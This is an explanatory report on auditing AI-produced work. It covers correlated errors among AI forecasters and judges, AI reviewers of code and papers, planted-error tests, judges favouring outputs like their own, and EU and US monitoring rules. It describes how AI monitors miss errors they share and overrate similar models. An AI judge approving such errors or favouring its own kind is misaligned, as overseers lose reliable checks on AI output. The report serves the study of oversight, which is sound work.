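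Forecasts are easier to check this way, because events eventually show which were right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. For people, the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3, based on other research. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But a gap this large suggests that asking a second model would have exposed few of the first one's bad forecasts.

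### When every method misses the same errors

Suppose a ministry holds 10,000 AI-written analyses of school programs, and 1,000 of them contain the official's mistake. Auditors check 300 of the analyses using only the printouts, find nothing wrong with the standard errors, and estimate that fewer than 1% have it. Two reviewers using the same printouts find mislabeled charts and typing errors, and the overlap between their lists suggests that few errors remain. The ministry plants more mislabeled charts, and the reviewers catch most of them. Later test scores don't reveal the 1,000 mistakes either.

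All four results look good and agree with one another, although a tenth of the analyses are wrong. A larger sample or a third reviewer with the same printouts wouldn't help. One statistician with the documents that describe how each authority assigned its program would quickly find the mistake. The ministry could then plant the same mistake in other printouts to see who notices.

An organization can estimate unreported errors of a given kind only if at least one checker, planted sample or outcome covers that kind. Spending on a checker with different information may therefore be worth more than paying for many more checks of the same kind.

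### Using AI systems as auditors

Human experts are expensive, and AI systems produce more than those experts can read. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) make this argument about code at OpenAI in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reports that an AI reviewer checks every proposed change to the company's internal code, and that over 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive. The checks don't depend on complaints. But developers can't react to a bug the reviewer didn't mention, so the 80% doesn't measure how many bugs it misses.

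AI auditors can also check old work. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a system that searches published machine learning papers for objective mistakes, such as faulty calculations and contradictions. One model lists possible errors, and a second tries to remove the false alarms.

The second step matters a great deal. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three models whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". All three flagged most of the articles, and Gemma 3 27B flagged almost every one. A brief manual check found that some of the alleged errors were not errors and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point. The number of articles flagged depended much more on the model than on the journal, so an organization could not take these counts at face value as a measure of errors in its articles.

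Some AI auditors instead miss most errors. The weakest reviewers in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* found under 3% of the errors planted in machine learning papers, even though developers had tuned them for such papers.

Several models together usually find more errors than one. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the best single model, GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of planted errors, and all the models together caught 83.3%. Adding human reviewers can also help. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence gave papers an AI review alongside the human ones, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed the people involved. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found problems a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, while 49.4% agreed that it overlooked points a human would probably have caught. These are opinions, and the respondents couldn't count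 problems that both the AI and human reviewers missed.

### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

*Context Engineering* calculates that two reviewers who each catch 55% of errors will together catch about 80% (1 − 0.45 × 0.45) if their misses are unrelated. If they miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing. AI models used as reviewers fall between these two cases.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even if they came from different companies.

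When an AI judge scores another model, it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates weaker models. It also marks down right answers that it would have got wrong, so it underrates stronger models. An older model that audits a newer one could therefore miss the mistakes they share and report some of the newer model's improvements as errors.

More recent models seem to have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. If each judge errs in 8% of cases, two independent judges would both err in 0.64%, and 7.7 times that is about 5%. So when one judge was wrong, another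 was wrong too roughly 60% of the time.

Faulty labels may explain part of this, since good judges will all appear to err on a case whose reference answer is wrong. When Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the labels for ten weaker judges, the correlation between the judges' errors barely changed. But those judges were already wrong in more than a third of cases. Even a few bad labels would matter much more for judges that err in only 8%.

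The same paper converts correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. The three frontier judges had a correlation of 0.56, so they gave as much information as 1.4 independent judges. The ten weaker ones, with a correlation of about 0.21, were equivalent to 3.5. Adding five weak judges to a group of six strong ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, because the weak judges made different mistakes. But a higher effective number doesn't always produce better decisions. The mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than that of the three frontier judges (93.3%). In Song's experiment, too, a cheap reviewer from another developer did no better than a second review by the original model.

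A majority vote of several models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, so an auditor could have a lawyer review the questions on which the models disagree, but the lawyer would not see those on which all the models gave the same wrong answer.

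*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It had models check whether long research reports and coding work met a list of requirements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research and 20.6% on coding. If overlap means the errors two models shared as a percentage of all errors either made, the figure for Hossain's judges would be about 44%. Many of the mistakes were about how strictly to read the requirements. For example, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as mandatory. Models may differ more in how strictly they read instructions than in what they wrongly believe. If so, a second model would be more useful for catching misread instructions than for catching false beliefs.

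### Do they favor outputs like their own?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This held after they controlled for the models' accuracy. In their example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

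It is less clear that a judge recognizes and prefers its own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that much of the apparent preference comes from judges' uncertainty on hard questions. After the paper controlled for this, the average preference almost vanished on a set of math problems, but 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers on a broad multiple-choice test.

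For an audit, why an AI judge approves a wrong answer matters less than the fact that it does. A judge that mistakes the answer for a correct one will approve it even if it doesn't favor the model that wrote it. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each combination of judge and model against cases with known answers. Hossain and colleagues likewise suggest using a small set of trusted examples. People still need to audit a random sample, but they can use it to measure the AI judge's accuracy, and the judge can then check everything else. This doesn't work if nobody can tell which answers in the sample are correct.

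How much information the auditor has can also matter, as it does for the school analysis. Trębacz reports that OpenAI's reviewer did significantly better when it could see the whole code repository instead of only the proposed change.

### Rules that require checks without a complaint

OpenAI reviews its internal code voluntarily, and the review covers what its staff merge, not what its customers receive. Official rules and guidance in Europe and the United States call for monitoring, but the main texts do not require random audits.

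*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is a nonbinding report published in March 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers for it. Participants described a lack of trusted standards for monitoring. One complained that which incidents people monitor depends heavily on news coverage, and another said that practitioners ignore the uncertainty in their measurements. The report documents these gaps but includes no guidance on how to fill them.

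In the fall of 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use, though the request created no new duty. According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, manufacturers' associations replied that existing quality rules, which include handling complaints and monitoring feedback, were enough. The American Hospital Association wanted the FDA to change its reporting form, which has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths but none for risks specific to AI. A better form would make reports more informative, but somebody would still have to notice a problem before filling it in.

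Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyze data on the systems' performance "actively and systematically", according to Standard Intelligence's summary. A company that only waited for complaints would struggle to meet that standard. But the article does not specify a method, so a provider might comply by analyzing logs and customer feedback without having an expert check a random sample.

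The date when the duty takes practical effect is also uncertain. The amending law of July 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026) postpones the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement doesn't mention Article 72, and Digital Policy Alert lists the monitoring duty for some regulated products as in force since August 2, 2026. However, the postponed part of the Act includes the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, a regulator would probably have trouble enforcing the duty against anyone. A one-off statistical analysis for a school authority would most likely not count as high-risk.

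The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office act against certain systems without waiting for a complaint, including those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can demand access to a system and appoint independent auditors. The office isn't required to use these powers, so their value will depend on how often it does. The European Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by September 2, 2027. The template could recommend random audits by qualified people, but companies would be free to choose another method.
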